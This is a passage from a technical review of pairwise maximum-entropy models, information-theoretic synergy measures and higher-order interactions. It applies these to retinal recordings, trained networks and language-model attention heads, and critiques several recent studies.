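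An RBM's likelihood can have several peaks, so two fits may find different hidden variables. RBMs may also be poor at finding some kinds of higher-order structure. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (di Sarra and Roudi, 2026) compares several kinds of hidden variable with random Gaussian weights. Linear ones produce only pair couplings, $J_{ij} = \sum_\mu w_{i\mu}w_{j\mu}$. With on/off or ReLU variables, distributions dominated by strong higher-order interactions are rare and hard to learn, and only exponential variables favour them. So a better likelihood from an RBM is evidence of higher-order structure, but failing to find a better likelihood is only weak evidence against it.

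### Random projections

Maoz, Tkačik and colleagues (2020), in *Learning probabilistic neural representations with randomly connected circuits*, choose the terms of the model at random. Each projection takes a few units, adds their states with random weights $a_{ij}$, and is on if the sum exceeds a threshold $\theta_i$. The model is the maximum-entropy distribution that matches how often each projection is on:

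$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big[-\sum_i \lambda_i\, g\Big(\sum_j a_{ij}s_j - \theta_i\Big)\Big],$$

where g is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Only the $\lambda_i$ are fitted, one per projection, and the likelihood is concave.

A single projection can contain both pair and triplet terms. If it is on when at least two of three units are on, then

$$g = s_1s_2 + s_1s_3 + s_2s_3 - 2s_1s_2s_3,$$

so its one parameter sets three couplings and a triplet interaction together. The best models used projections with about four inputs for monkey prefrontal cortex and seven for visual cortex.

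With 2,000 projections, the random projection model predicted the frequencies of individual patterns better than the pairwise model for both 70 visual neurons and 50 prefrontal neurons. A pairwise model has 2,485 parameters for 70 neurons and 1,275 for 50, so the random projection model had fewer parameters only for the visual neurons. Its advantage in prediction was clearest with a few hundred samples, which give very noisy estimates of pair averages.

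For all 178 visual neurons, Meshulam and Bialek report that 1,000 projections achieved more than half of the improvement that the pairwise and K-pairwise models offer. Fully matching those models took about 15,000 projections, nearly as many as the pairwise model has parameters. Maoz and colleagues could reduce the number needed by discarding projections with small $\lambda_i$ and drawing new ones. They also warn that a model with more projections than training samples may overfit.

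Mayzel and Schneidman (2024), in *Homeostatic synaptic normalization optimizes learning in network models of neural population codes*, instead adjusted the weights inside each projection. On groups of 50 neurons, this improved held-out likelihood when there were few projections, but not when there were many. With adjustable weights, the number of parameters becomes the number of projections times the number of inputs to each, and the fit may no longer reach the best solution.

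A more basic drawback of random projections for interpreting a network is that different random draws give almost equally good models, so no particular projection or $\lambda_i$ has much meaning. The method is useful for estimating how much structure a pairwise model misses, but it is poorly suited to finding which units are responsible.

### Synergy without higher-order interactions

Information theory offers measures of joint dependence that don't require choosing a model. One of them, total correlation (TC), is another name for the multi-information. O-information compares the total correlation of n units with that of the n groups obtained by leaving out one unit at a time:

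$$\Omega(X) = -(n-2)\,TC(X) + \sum_j TC(X_{-j}).$$

Synergy is information that a group of units carries jointly but no smaller group carries, while redundancy is information that several units each carry. Ω is negative when synergy outweighs redundancy and positive when redundancy outweighs synergy. For three units, Ω is the sum of the three pairwise mutual informations minus the total correlation.

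It is tempting to treat synergy as a sign of higher-order interactions, but either can occur without the other dominating. These are the values for some small examples:

| Three units | TC (bits) | Ω (bits) | Needs a triplet term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one fair bit | 2 | +1 | No |
| Two fair bits and their XOR | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Two fair bits and their AND | 0.81 | −0.19 | No |
| Three units, each pair favouring opposite states | 0.37 | −0.14 | No |
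| The three code features | 0.19 | +0.02 | Yes |

The fourth row is a pairwise model with states coded as +1 and −1, no fields and a coupling of −1 for every pair. Each coupling favors opposite states, but at least two of the three units must always be in the same state, so the couplings cannot all be satisfied. Physicists call this frustration. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) calculated Ω over a grid of such three-unit models, with each coupling between −1 and 1. Synergy dominated in 45% of them, mostly the frustrated ones, although none contains a triplet interaction.

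Unlike entropy, an interaction also depends on which state is called "on". XOR and its negation both have an Ω of −1 bit, but their triplet interactions have opposite signs. Jansma shows that interactions, together with their counterparts measured from the all-on pattern, can distinguish all six two-input logic gates, which mutual information cannot do.

Another limitation of O-information is that it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, and it adds up across independent groups. An XOR trio and a separate trio of identical bits together have an Ω of zero, as six independent units would.

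The choice of model can determine the sign of Ω in advance. Liardi and colleagues prove that Ω is at least zero for any distribution whose dependencies form a tree. The tree fitted to 1,485 hippocampal neurons therefore could not have shown more synergy than redundancy. By contrast, Ω is never positive when one unit is a function of several independent inputs, as in AND and XOR.

### How much synergy a pairwise fit misses

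Liardi and colleagues argue that large systems are normally synergistic and that pairwise models understate this synergy. For binary units, they drew the probabilities of all $2^n$ patterns from a Dirichlet distribution. The average Ω falls without limit as n grows. When the Dirichlet distribution is uniform, making every possible table of probabilities equally likely, each added unit lowers the average by about 0.28 bits once n is large.

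The result for continuous variables is similar. Finding an eight-variable Gaussian distribution with a positive Ω took more than 1,000 random draws. A Gaussian has no interactions beyond pairs, so a pairwise model can represent a great deal of synergy.

They then tested how much synergy fitted models retain, using 3, 6 and 9 variables. They fitted pairwise (Ising) models to the random binary distributions and single Gaussians to random mixtures of Gaussians. The fitted means and covariances were within 1% of the originals on average, but Ω was consistently higher in the fitted models, and the gap widened with more variables. A higher Ω could mean more redundancy instead of less synergy, so they also computed the S-information, which adds the two together. It was lower in the fitted models, which suggests that they had lost synergy.

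For three binary units, this result could not have been otherwise. The pairwise model preserves every pair's joint distribution and therefore the three mutual informations. Its total correlation is $I_2$, where the original's is $I_N$, so Ω must rise by exactly

$$\Omega_{\text{fit}} - \Omega_{\text{true}} = I_N - I_2 \ge 0.$$

The experiment is more informative at six and nine variables, because a pairwise fit does not preserve the total correlation of larger subgroups.

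The relevance of these random distributions to neural networks is less clear. Liardi and colleagues acknowledge that their data are synthetic and that real systems may be less synergistic, for instance because evolution favours redundancy as protection against errors. The binary case is especially unlike a recorded population. In a typical probability table drawn from the simplest Dirichlet distribution with nine units, every unit is on about half the time and pair correlations are around 0.04. The total correlation averages 0.60 bits for all nine units, but only 0.32 bits for any eight of them. Pairs account for less than a tenth of the dependence, so a pairwise model would miss most of it.

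The retina is very different. Its cells are mostly silent, and pairwise correlations explain about 90% of the dependence among ten of them. A trained network might be closer to either case. Training could favor units that combine several inputs, which creates synergy, but it could also produce many near-copies of a useful feature. The study is a good reason not to treat matching covariances as evidence that synergy is absent. It doesn't estimate how much synergy a pairwise fit to a trained network would miss, and measurements of synergy in attention heads are a better guide to that.

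### Choosing a model

*Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity* (2016) tests whether maximizing entropy is a good way to choose among the distributions that match the measured pair averages. It compares the pairwise model with random distributions that have the same means and correlations. The pairwise model was usually closer to the true distribution than a typical random alternative, and almost always so in groups as small as eight. The exceptions had strong correlations. When a pairwise model fails, it is therefore usually better to measure additional statistics and add them to the model than to choose another distribution with the same pair averages.

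Held-out likelihood is the fairest way to compare the candidates. The overfitting cost of 1/(2M) nats per pattern for each coupling applies to other parameters too. For 100 units and 100,000 independent samples, the totals are roughly as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Cost (nats per pattern) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 5,050 | 0.025 | No higher-order interactions |
| All triplets | 166,750 | 0.83 | Most triplets are too rare to measure |
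| K-pairwise | 5,148 | 0.026 | The added term treats all units alike |
| RBM, 20 hidden variables | 2,120 | 0.011 | Several possible solutions |
| sRBM, 20 hidden variables | 7,070 | 0.035 | Several possible solutions |
| 2,000 random projections | 2,000 | 0.010 | Terms have no individual meaning |

Triplet terms would improve the model only if they captured more than about 0.8 nats of additional structure. With a billion independent tokens, that threshold would fall below 0.0001 nats, although the rarest triplets would still be poorly measured.

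If there are too few data to set some aside for testing, one can subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood of the training data. Akaike's information criterion subtracts 1 for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln M$ for each parameter, where $M$ is the number of samples. This is 5.8 for 100,000 samples, so it favours smaller models. Both criteria assume that samples are independent, but neighbouring tokens are not. They are also unreliable for models with hidden variables, where different weights can produce the same distribution. Köster and colleagues instead used held-out likelihood to choose a sparsity penalty, which switched off unneeded hidden variables.

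A further test is to add a single hidden variable and see whether it improves held-out likelihood as much as many triplet terms do. It would for the code features, because all their interactions come from one property of the text. A researcher could then look at the tokens on which the hidden variable is probably on and find that they are code. The interactions would vanish within the code tokens alone.

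A model with one hidden variable can fit well even when the units do not share a cause. If the model also has direct couplings, the hidden variable can reproduce XOR by taking the place of the missing AND unit. Without direct couplings it cannot, because the recorded units would have to be independent given the hidden variable's state. Fitting the model both with and without couplings can therefore help distinguish the two explanations. If the model without couplings fits equally well, a shared property of the input is the likelier explanation. If the couplings are essential, the hidden variable may correspond to a unit that the network computes but the researcher has not recorded.

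## What has been measured in vision and language models

Nobody seems to have published a pairwise maximum-entropy fit to the on/off patterns of raw hidden units in a trained image or language network, and no study of such units appears to report $I_2/I_N$, the measure that Schneidman and colleagues used for the retina. In the known direct fits to language models, Xu modeled attention heads and Bhalla and colleagues modeled SAE features. The evidence on hidden units is indirect and comes from thresholded images, related statistics of trained networks, and measurements on attention heads.

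### A good fit to 16 pixels and a bad one to 1,024

*Near-Maximum Entropy Models for Binary Neural Representations of Natural Images* (Bethge and Berens, 2007) is the closest early case. It considers units that switch on when a weighted sum of an image's pixels exceeds a threshold. A first-layer hidden unit does the same if the researcher records only whether it is on. In the experiments, however, each unit took a single pixel as input and was on if that pixel was brighter than the median, so the study involved no trained network.

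A patch of 4 × 4 pixels has 65,536 possible patterns, few enough to count directly from two million patches of natural photographs. Bethge and Berens replaced the pairwise model with the thresholded Gaussian model, which is much easier to fit. They checked this substitution on simulated pairwise models with random fields and couplings. The entropies of the two models differed by less than 0.002% for up to ten units and less than 0.5% for up to twenty, and limited sampling probably explains most of the larger difference.

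They compared models with data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and one bit for distributions that share no patterns. For 16 pixels, the independent model was 0.839 bits away from the photographs. The thresholded Gaussian model was less than 0.015 bits away, compared with 0.006 to 0.007 bits between two separate samples of real patches. Pair statistics therefore described 16 pixels almost completely. This result is more informative than a good fit to ten quiet neurons, because an average of eight pixels are on at a time.

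The fit still failed for larger patches. Patches of 32 × 32 pixels have too many possible patterns to count, so Bethge and Berens drew samples from the model and compared them with real patches only by eye. The difference is obvious, since the real patches showed recognisable objects and the samples looked like blotchy noise. The pairwise model itself would probably not help, because it adds even less structure of its own.

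When the extrapolation that had put the retina's limit at about 200 cells was repeated for pixels, it implied that their joint entropy would fall to zero at around 50 pixels, roughly a 7 × 7 patch. Samples from the model showed nothing unusual at that size.

A trained first layer differs from this case because its units combine many pixels. But Bethge and Berens argue that a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinearity can do little to remove the higher-order correlations in natural images. If they are right, large groups of first-layer units should still have some of those correlations.

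### Means and covariances in trained networks

We might expect simpler statistics in deeper layers because each unit there sums many others, and a sum of many weakly dependent terms is approximately Gaussian. In *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) used this to follow the means and covariances of activations through fully connected networks. They describe departures from a Gaussian by higher-order cumulants, such as the triplet correlation $C_{ijk}$, which is the third-order cumulant of three units. If a layer's weights are independent, an nth-order cumulant of its weighted sums scales as $N^{1-n/2}$, where N is the number of inputs. With a hundred inputs, third-order cumulants shrink by a factor of ten and fourth-order ones by a factor of a hundred.

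A network's weighted sums transform means and covariances separately, and the nonlinearity then mixes them, which lets the network use pairwise correlations. In one test by Fischer and colleagues, two classes of input have the same means and a variance of 0.3 in each of two coordinates, but the covariance between the coordinates is +0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. A unit that adds the two coordinates has a variance of 1.1 for the first class and 0.1 for the second. If the means are zero and the nonlinearity is $z + 0.5z^2$, which they used in many experiments, the unit's mean output is 0.55 for the first class and 0.05 for the second. The next layer can then tell the classes apart by their means.

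To find out how much of a network's performance such statistics explain, they computed a mean and a covariance matrix for each of the handwritten digits in MNIST. They chose the weights that minimised a loss calculated only from these statistics as they passed through the layers, then ran an ordinary network with those weights on real test images. Its accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower than that of networks trained on the images themselves, which reached about 94% or more. Ordinary training on artificial images, drawn from one Gaussian per digit, accounted for 2.4 of those points. Most of the drop therefore came from removing higher-order structure from the input rather than from ignoring it inside the network.

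Fischer and colleagues confirmed the special role of the first layer with a second task, in which two classes had identical means and covariances but different third-order cumulants. Networks with weights chosen from means and covariances alone performed at chance. Including the third-order cumulants in the first layer raised accuracy nearly to that of ordinary networks, which reached about 96%.

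This is good evidence about which statistics are useful for classification, but weaker evidence about the distribution of patterns, $P(s)$. A complete network classified the test images, and its hidden units could have any joint distribution. The experiment shows that means and covariances are enough to find good weights, but it does not show that they describe the activations those weights produce. Suppose one hidden unit identifies the class perfectly and three others are two random bits and their exclusive-or. Means and covariances then explain all of the accuracy, although a pairwise model misses all of the dependence among the three units. Small cumulants can also add up over a layer's many triplets, much as weak pair correlations do in the retina.

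The researchers also gave each digit its own Gaussian, whereas a pairwise model fitted to all digits together has only one set of couplings. When the digits are pooled, digit identity acts as a shared variable that can create interactions of every order.

Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, are harder to interpret. Weights chosen from means and covariances gave an accuracy of 37.6%, compared with 34.8% for ordinary training. Fischer and colleagues suggest that fully connected networks with so many inputs use little besides means and covariances. But both scores are far below those of convolutional networks, which may do better partly because they use higher-order structure.

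Still, the work suggests a testable prediction. If a layer's weighted sums are roughly Gaussian within one class, its units' on/off patterns follow a thresholded Gaussian model, which is close to the pairwise model for small groups of moderately active units. A pairwise model should therefore fit well for images of a single digit, and less well for all digits together or for large groups of rarely active units.

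Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, come closer to measuring the dependence among hidden units themselves, since total correlation is the multi-information. They divided MNIST test images into 20 clusters of similar images and concentrated on a cluster that mixes 4s and 9s. For each hidden layer, an algorithm called Linear CorEx looked for a few factors, each a noisy weighted sum of the units, that together explain as much of the total correlation as possible. They did this for ten pairs of networks at each depth. The two networks in a pair started from the same weights, but only one of them used dropout, at a rate of 50%. The average total correlation explained by the first five factors was:

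| Layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, first | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Two hidden layers, second | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| Three hidden layers, first | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Three hidden layers, second | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Three hidden layers, third | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Total correlation rises with depth, and dropout roughly doubles it in every layer but the first, plausibly because training with randomly dropped units favors keeping the same information in several of them. The rise with depth may simply occur because later layers separate 4s from 9s, which makes all the units that respond differently to the two digits correlated.

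Despite the paper's title, these numbers cannot show whether the units have higher-order interactions. Linear CorEx treats the activations as jointly Gaussian, and the total correlation of Gaussian variables depends only on their correlation matrix R:

$$TC = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det R.$$

For 200 units with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, the Gaussian estimate is about 33 nats. A Gaussian has no interactions beyond pairs, so the estimate assumes that pairs account for all the dependence. Dropout could also raise $I_2/I_N$ by creating near-copies of units.

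The factors picked out units with a specific role. Kerby and colleagues deleted the 50 first-layer units most related to the first factor, a quarter of the layer. Accuracy fell sharply on clusters containing 4s and 9s but hardly changed on most of the others. Deleting 80 units, or 40%, of the second layer had a similarly selective effect, but deleting the quarter of that layer most related to another factor did little damage anywhere. For these tests, the algorithm's input also included the network's output scores for each digit, so it is less surprising that a factor is related to particular digits. Deleting the same number of random units would show how much of the damage depends on which units are chosen.

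### Synergy among attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (January 2026), Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues measured synergy in much larger models, but between attention heads instead of hidden units. They had language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families generate 100-token responses to prompts ranging from grammar corrections to emotional dialogues. At each token, they recorded only the norm, or length, of each head's output vector. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they measured the norms of experts, subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens.

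For every pair of heads, they asked what the current norms reveal about the pair's next norms. Partial information decomposition splits this information into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

Here $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the current norms and $Y$ is the next pair of norms. Unique information is available from only one of the heads. Each head's information about $Y$ is its unique part plus the redundant part. That gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of the unknowns. This study bases redundancy on the smaller of the two heads' contributions. It then splits the next state in the same way, which gives 16 terms. It keeps only the synergy that persists as synergy and the redundancy that persists as redundancy.

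Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the attention heads by their average synergy and by their average redundancy across all pairings, then subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, heads in the middle layers were mainly synergistic and heads in the early and late layers were mainly redundant. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, which has saved versions from throughout training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually.

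They also tested whether the ranking matters for behaviour:

- Switching heads off in order of synergy changed the models' next-token predictions more than switching them off in random order.
- Adding noise to the 25% most synergistic heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random or redundant heads.
- Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B worked best when it updated only the most synergistic half of the heads. Over five runs of each kind, the gain was about 1.4 standard deviations over a random half and about 5.0 over the most redundant half.
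- Supervised training, in which the model learns from worked solutions, showed no significant difference between the three groups.

These interventions are good evidence that the ranking finds heads that matter, but weaker evidence that the heads matter because of their synergy. The synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers, so a comparison with random heads from the whole model can't distinguish the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. Depth is not an obvious explanation either, since other researchers have removed middle layers from language models with little loss of performance. Choosing the comparison heads from the same layers would help settle the question.

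The definition of redundancy can also make independent heads look both redundant and synergistic. Suppose the norms of two independent heads are each high or low with equal probability, and each stays the same at the next token with probability 0.89. Each head then carries half a bit about the next state, and the two together carry one bit. The minimum rule counts half a bit as redundant and half a bit as synergistic. Splitting the next state by a minimum rule as well raises the persistent synergy to a full bit and lowers the persistent redundancy to zero. Some middle-layer heads might therefore rank as synergistic because their activity is persistent and largely independent of other heads, which is nearly the opposite of integration.

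Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that the minimum rule may be unsuitable for non-Gaussian variables, where it gives an upper bound on redundancy. Because the mutual informations are fixed, the resulting synergy is also an upper bound. They also point out that the head study, which Rosas co-wrote, measures synergy only between pairs.

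Pairwise synergy through time describes how two heads predict their own next states, whereas a triplet interaction describes the pattern at a single moment, so the study doesn't estimate how much dependence a pairwise model of the heads would miss. A head's norm also leaves out the direction of its output, which carries most of what the head contributes to the next layer.

Measuring triples of heads directly would be more relevant, and Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, attempts this. The theory behind the study treats heads as agents in a game, but its simplifying assumptions reduce the calculation to ordinary joint entropies. Bouchaffra ran GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama on 500 examples from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For each head, he recorded the sequence of positions that received its largest attention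 weight and ignored the other weights. He then estimated the entropies of single heads, pairs and triples by counting. With the sign used for the reported results, the score for a triple is

$$\Delta_{ijk} = H_{ij} + H_{ik} + H_{jk} - H_i - H_j - H_k - H_{ijk},$$

which is O-information with its sign reversed. A negative score therefore means that redundancy outweighs synergy. Every triple he computed was negative, and the GPT-2 and BERT results come from the first layer.

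The sample appears far too small to support this. An entropy estimated by counting 500 examples cannot exceed ln 500, or 6.215 nats. Bouchaffra reports mutual information of about 6.215 nats for nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer, which is possible only if each head produced a different sequence on all 500 examples. In that case, two unrelated heads would also appear to share 6.215 nats, and three unrelated heads would score −6.215.

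The GPT-2 numbers have the same problem. One head has a lower entropy than the rest, and the triple that includes it scores −5.403. The formula gives exactly this score if that head's entropy is 5.403 and every other entropy in the formula is at the ceiling. So we can't tell from these scores whether the heads are redundant. Finding out would take many more examples or a much coarser description of each head's attention.

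Bouchaffra also used the entropies to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. When he removed 12% or fewer, random choices sometimes did better. A head's score is its own entropy plus half the sum of its mutual information with the other heads in its layer. Where the counts are at their ceiling, the score ranks heads by how varied their attention is. Because the score contains no triple terms, the pruning results do not support the claim about triples, though they may be useful in practice.

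### Treating weights as couplings

Some papers on Ising models of neural networks never fit a model to activations. Stosic, Stosic and Stosic (2022), in *Ising models of deep neural networks*, took the weights of 11 pretrained transformers and declared them to be the couplings. Each neuron becomes a spin with the value +1 or −1, and each configuration of the spins has an energy

$$E = -\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,S_i S_j,$$

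where the sum covers neurons in neighbouring layers. They estimated how many configurations exist at each energy, then repeated the calculation after shuffling the weights.

Trained weights generally allowed a wider range of energies than shuffled weights. In BERT-base, the range was 2.74 per spin, compared with 0.90 after shuffling. The difference was much smaller in some models, and for the image model DeiT-base the ranges were almost equal, at 0.44 and 0.43. Shuffling a fifth of the weights in BERT-base was enough to remove the difference. The results show that training arranges weights in a non-random way across layers.

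Stosic and colleagues suggest that the energy range could measure, without test data, how well a network has been trained. But in their own results for the language model OPT-125m, the range hardly changed between shuffling 20% and 50% of the weights, even though the error on one language task grew more than 300-fold.

The weights also don't determine which patterns occur. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, and every unit is on for the same inputs as before. A pairwise model fitted to the patterns would stay the same, but the unit's weight-based couplings would grow or shrink tenfold, which would change the energies. The method also ignores biases, normalisation and the residual connections that carry information past each layer.

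Stosic and colleagues find that the specific heat of OPT-125m peaks at a temperature of 0.11, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. In the retinal studies, T = 1 corresponded to the fitted model, but no temperature in the weight-based model corresponds to the network as it runs. The position of the peak therefore cannot show whether the network's activations are near a critical point.

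## How the choice of inputs changes the result

The couplings depend on the inputs as well as the weights. Two researchers could therefore fit the same units in the same network using different inputs and disagree about whether a pairwise model is enough, and each could be right for the inputs they used.

### The XOR circuit on different inputs

In the XOR circuit with input bits a and b and output c, a pairwise model captures none of the multi-information when all four inputs are equally frequent. With the same weights, it captures all of the multi-information when (0,0) appears half the time, (1,0) and (0,1) appear a quarter of the time each, and (1,1) never appears.

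Only three patterns can then occur: all units off, a and c on, or b and c on. The joint entropy is 1.5 bits. Separately, a and b have 0.811 bits each and c has 1 bit, so the multi-information is 2.623 − 1.5 = 1.123 bits. A pairwise model captures all of it, because only one distribution matches both the means and the pair averages. The pair averages show that c is on whenever a or b is on, and that a and b are never on together. The means show that c is on exactly as often as a and b combined.

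Without the input (1,1), XOR gives the same outputs as OR, so no statistic of the recorded patterns, of any order, could distinguish the two, even though the circuit is no simpler than before.

We can also work out what happens when (1,1) is merely rare. Any distribution with the same pair averages as the circuit must move the same probability t from each of the four patterns the circuit can produce to each of the four it can't. The pairwise model is the one whose triplet interaction is zero, which requires

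$$t^4 = (f_{00}-t)(f_{10}-t)(f_{01}-t)(f_{11}-t),$$

where each f is the frequency of an input. If (1,0) and (0,1) stay at a quarter each and (0,0) takes up the rest, the results are:

| Frequency of (1,1) | Multi-information (bits) | Share captured by pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 100% |
| 1% | 1.08 | 82% |
| 5% | 1.03 | 43% |
| 10% | 1.01 | 18% |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0% |

The total dependence hardly changes, but the pairwise share goes from all of it to none. At 1%, the model wrongly predicts that c is on nearly every time a and b are both on, so it has in effect fitted OR.

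Whether pairs suffice therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network. A value of $I_2/I_N$ for a trained network would mean little without a description of the images or texts used to measure it.

### Natural films and artificial stimuli

Neuroscientists can change the inputs to a real circuit by showing the same retina different stimuli. *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* (2013) compares retinal responses to natural movies and to white-noise checkerboards, whose squares flicker independently. Pairs of ganglion cells were only modestly more correlated during the movies, and much less correlated than a model with fixed response properties predicted. A fixed model did account for the increase when the stimuli had purely spatial correlations. The comparison uses measured correlations rather than maximum-entropy fits.

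The gap arises because the retina adapts. During the movies, the cells responded faster and changed their sensitivity in a way that opposed the change in contrast, so changing the stimulus also changed the circuit. A trained network with frozen weights cannot adapt in this way, so its correlations may follow its inputs more closely than a retina's do.

Different natural films can also give different statistics. *The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code* (2017) compares one retina's responses to films of grass swaying in the wind and ripples on water. The pair correlations and the distribution of the number of active cells differed significantly between the films, but the specific heat of the fitted models sharpened similarly. Similar results on a summary measure such as the specific heat are therefore not evidence that the individual couplings are similar.

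The shape of the shared input's distribution seems to matter most for whether a pairwise model suffices. Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2014), in *When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?*, simulated small retinal circuits and measured how far their activity patterns were from the pairwise model. Under constant light, the patterns of three simulated ganglion cells were only 0.00003 bits away. They also compared distributions of the shared input in a simpler model, where each cell adds that input to private noise and applies a threshold. One single-peaked, skewed distribution gave a distance of 0.0013 bits. A two-peaked distribution could raise the distance to 0.091 bits, still far below the one bit for XOR.

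Barreiro and colleagues suggest that pairwise models work well in the retina partly because its early stages smooth two-peaked light signals into single-peaked ones before they reach the ganglion cells. This explanation comes from simulations and has limits. They also cite recordings by Ganmor and colleagues in which pairwise models failed for about 100 cells under natural stimuli.

Many properties of text are two-valued, such as whether a passage is source code. The three code features from earlier share a two-valued cause like this, and their joint distribution is about 0.02 bits from the pairwise model. There is no obvious reason for a language model to smooth out such a distinction, and training may well sharpen it. We might therefore expect the pairwise model to fit worse on a mixture of code and prose than on either alone.

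### Couplings that suit the inputs

A network may also learn different weights from different inputs. Fitzgerald and Sharpee (2009), in *Maximally informative pairwise interactions in networks*, asked which couplings would make a network's patterns carry as much information as possible about a given kind of input.

In their model, each neuron has a boundary that separates the inputs for which it is on from those for which it is off. Its response is unreliable close to the boundary, and a parameter η measures this noise. The information equals the entropy of the patterns minus η times the total input probability density along the boundaries. They looked for the boundaries that maximise the information for a fixed average probability P of a neuron being on.

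For two neurons with a two-dimensional Gaussian input, the best boundaries are straight lines at right angles, which make the neurons independent, so their coupling is zero. For uniformly distributed inputs, the best boundaries are circles that overlap just enough to make the neurons independent, so the coupling is again zero.

To imitate natural stimuli, Fitzgerald and Sharpee used a Laplace distribution, $P(x,y) \propto \exp(-|x|-|y|)$, in which extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. With these inputs, the curvature of the best boundaries changes abruptly where they cross, by an amount proportional to the coupling divided by η. The coupling is positive when P is below 1/2, negative when it is above, and zero at 1/2. The two input coordinates are independent in this distribution, so the coupling cannot come from a correlation between them.

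The coupling also grows with the noise η and vanishes as η goes to zero, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no couplings for a deterministic network, whatever its inputs. This is probably wrong for trained networks, because they learn to reduce prediction error rather than to maximise information at a fixed level of activity. But the result means we can't assume that two networks trained on different data would have the same couplings, even if we later recorded both on the same inputs.

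### Predicting one neuron from the others

Input frequencies are also at the centre of a current dispute about biological neurons. It concerns a conditional version of the maximum-entropy model, which takes the states x of some neurons as given and predicts the state y of another. In *Minimal Models of Multidimensional Computations*, Fitzgerald, Sincich and Sharpee (2011) showed that for a two-state output, the least structured rule consistent with chosen averages is a logistic function. If those averages are the output's mean and its joint activity with each input, the rule is

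$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-b - \sum_i w_i x_i\big)}.$$

This is the same additive formula as in pseudo-likelihood, with no products of inputs.

Lynn (preprint 2025, journal version May 2026) applied this model to recordings from mouse hippocampus, mouse visual cortex and the worm *C. elegans*. The model explains most of the variability of single neurons, and about 90% in the mouse data. It also predicts averages it was not fitted to. In the hippocampus, the predictions were within experimental error for 99.85% of the averages involving the output and two inputs, and for 99.89% of those involving three inputs. Lynn concludes that simple computations, without interactions between inputs, account for most neuronal activity.

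This is strong as a claim about prediction. If the inputs already remove 90% of the uncertainty about a neuron, products of inputs can remove at most the other 10%. But Safaai and Sabatini object to the further claim that the neuron itself doesn't combine its inputs.

### How an interaction hides in single-input weights

Their argument resembles omitted-variable bias in statistics. Suppose the true log-odds contain a term $\lambda x_1 x_2$, but the model has only single-input terms. If the product roughly equals $\alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ on the inputs that occur, the fit can absorb most of the interaction by adding $\lambda\beta_1$ and $\lambda\beta_2$ to the two weights. Only the part that this approximation misses shows up as error. For small λ, Safaai and Sabatini give the shift in the fitted parameters as

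$$\hat\theta - \theta_0 \approx I_{FF}^{-1} I_{FG}\,\lambda.$$

$I_{FF}$ contains the covariances among the included terms, and $I_{FG}$ contains the covariances between included and omitted terms. Both are computed as averages that give more weight to inputs for which the response is uncertain. If $I_{FG}$ is zero, the omitted terms do not affect the single-input weights.

For binary inputs it usually isn't zero, because of the identity that relates the product of two units to one of them alone. To derive it, take $\delta_i = x_i - p_i$ as before. Since $x_i^2 = x_i$, we have

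$$(\delta_i + p_i)^2 = \delta_i + p_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta_i^2 = (1-2p_i)\,\delta_i + p_i(1-p_i).$$

Multiplying by $\delta_j$ and averaging removes the last term, because $\delta_j$ has mean zero. What remains is

$$E[\delta_i^2\,\delta_j] = (1-2p_i)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j).$$

The left side is the covariance between the product $\delta_i\delta_j$ and $\delta_i$. If two units are each on for 10% of inputs and both on for 5%, the two single-unit terms account for 49% of the variance of the product.

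An additive model can fit well even when the response rule is not additive. In a simulation, Safaai and Sabatini arranged eight inputs in four pairs. A pair changed the output's log-odds only when exactly one of its members was on, as in XOR. When both members of a pair were on together just 0.5% of the time, the additive model captured 91% of the information that the inputs carried about the output. It also predicted the averages involving two, three and four inputs with $R^2$ values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96. Under the same response rule, but with all input states equally likely, the model captured almost none of the information, and its predictions were worse than guessing the mean.

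Recording more neurons does not solve the problem. In another simulation, the outputs depended only on products of three inputs. Increasing the number of inputs from three to ten raised the share that the additive model captured from 55% to 87%, because more combinations could stand in for the missing terms. Cross-validation doesn't help either, since the held-out data have the same input frequencies.

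Unbalanced inputs can also bias the result against the additive model. With an asymmetric, AND-like rule, the model did well when all states were equally likely but badly with the unbalanced inputs, because those inputs rarely included the state that produced a strong response. When the rule was additive, the model did well with both sets of inputs.

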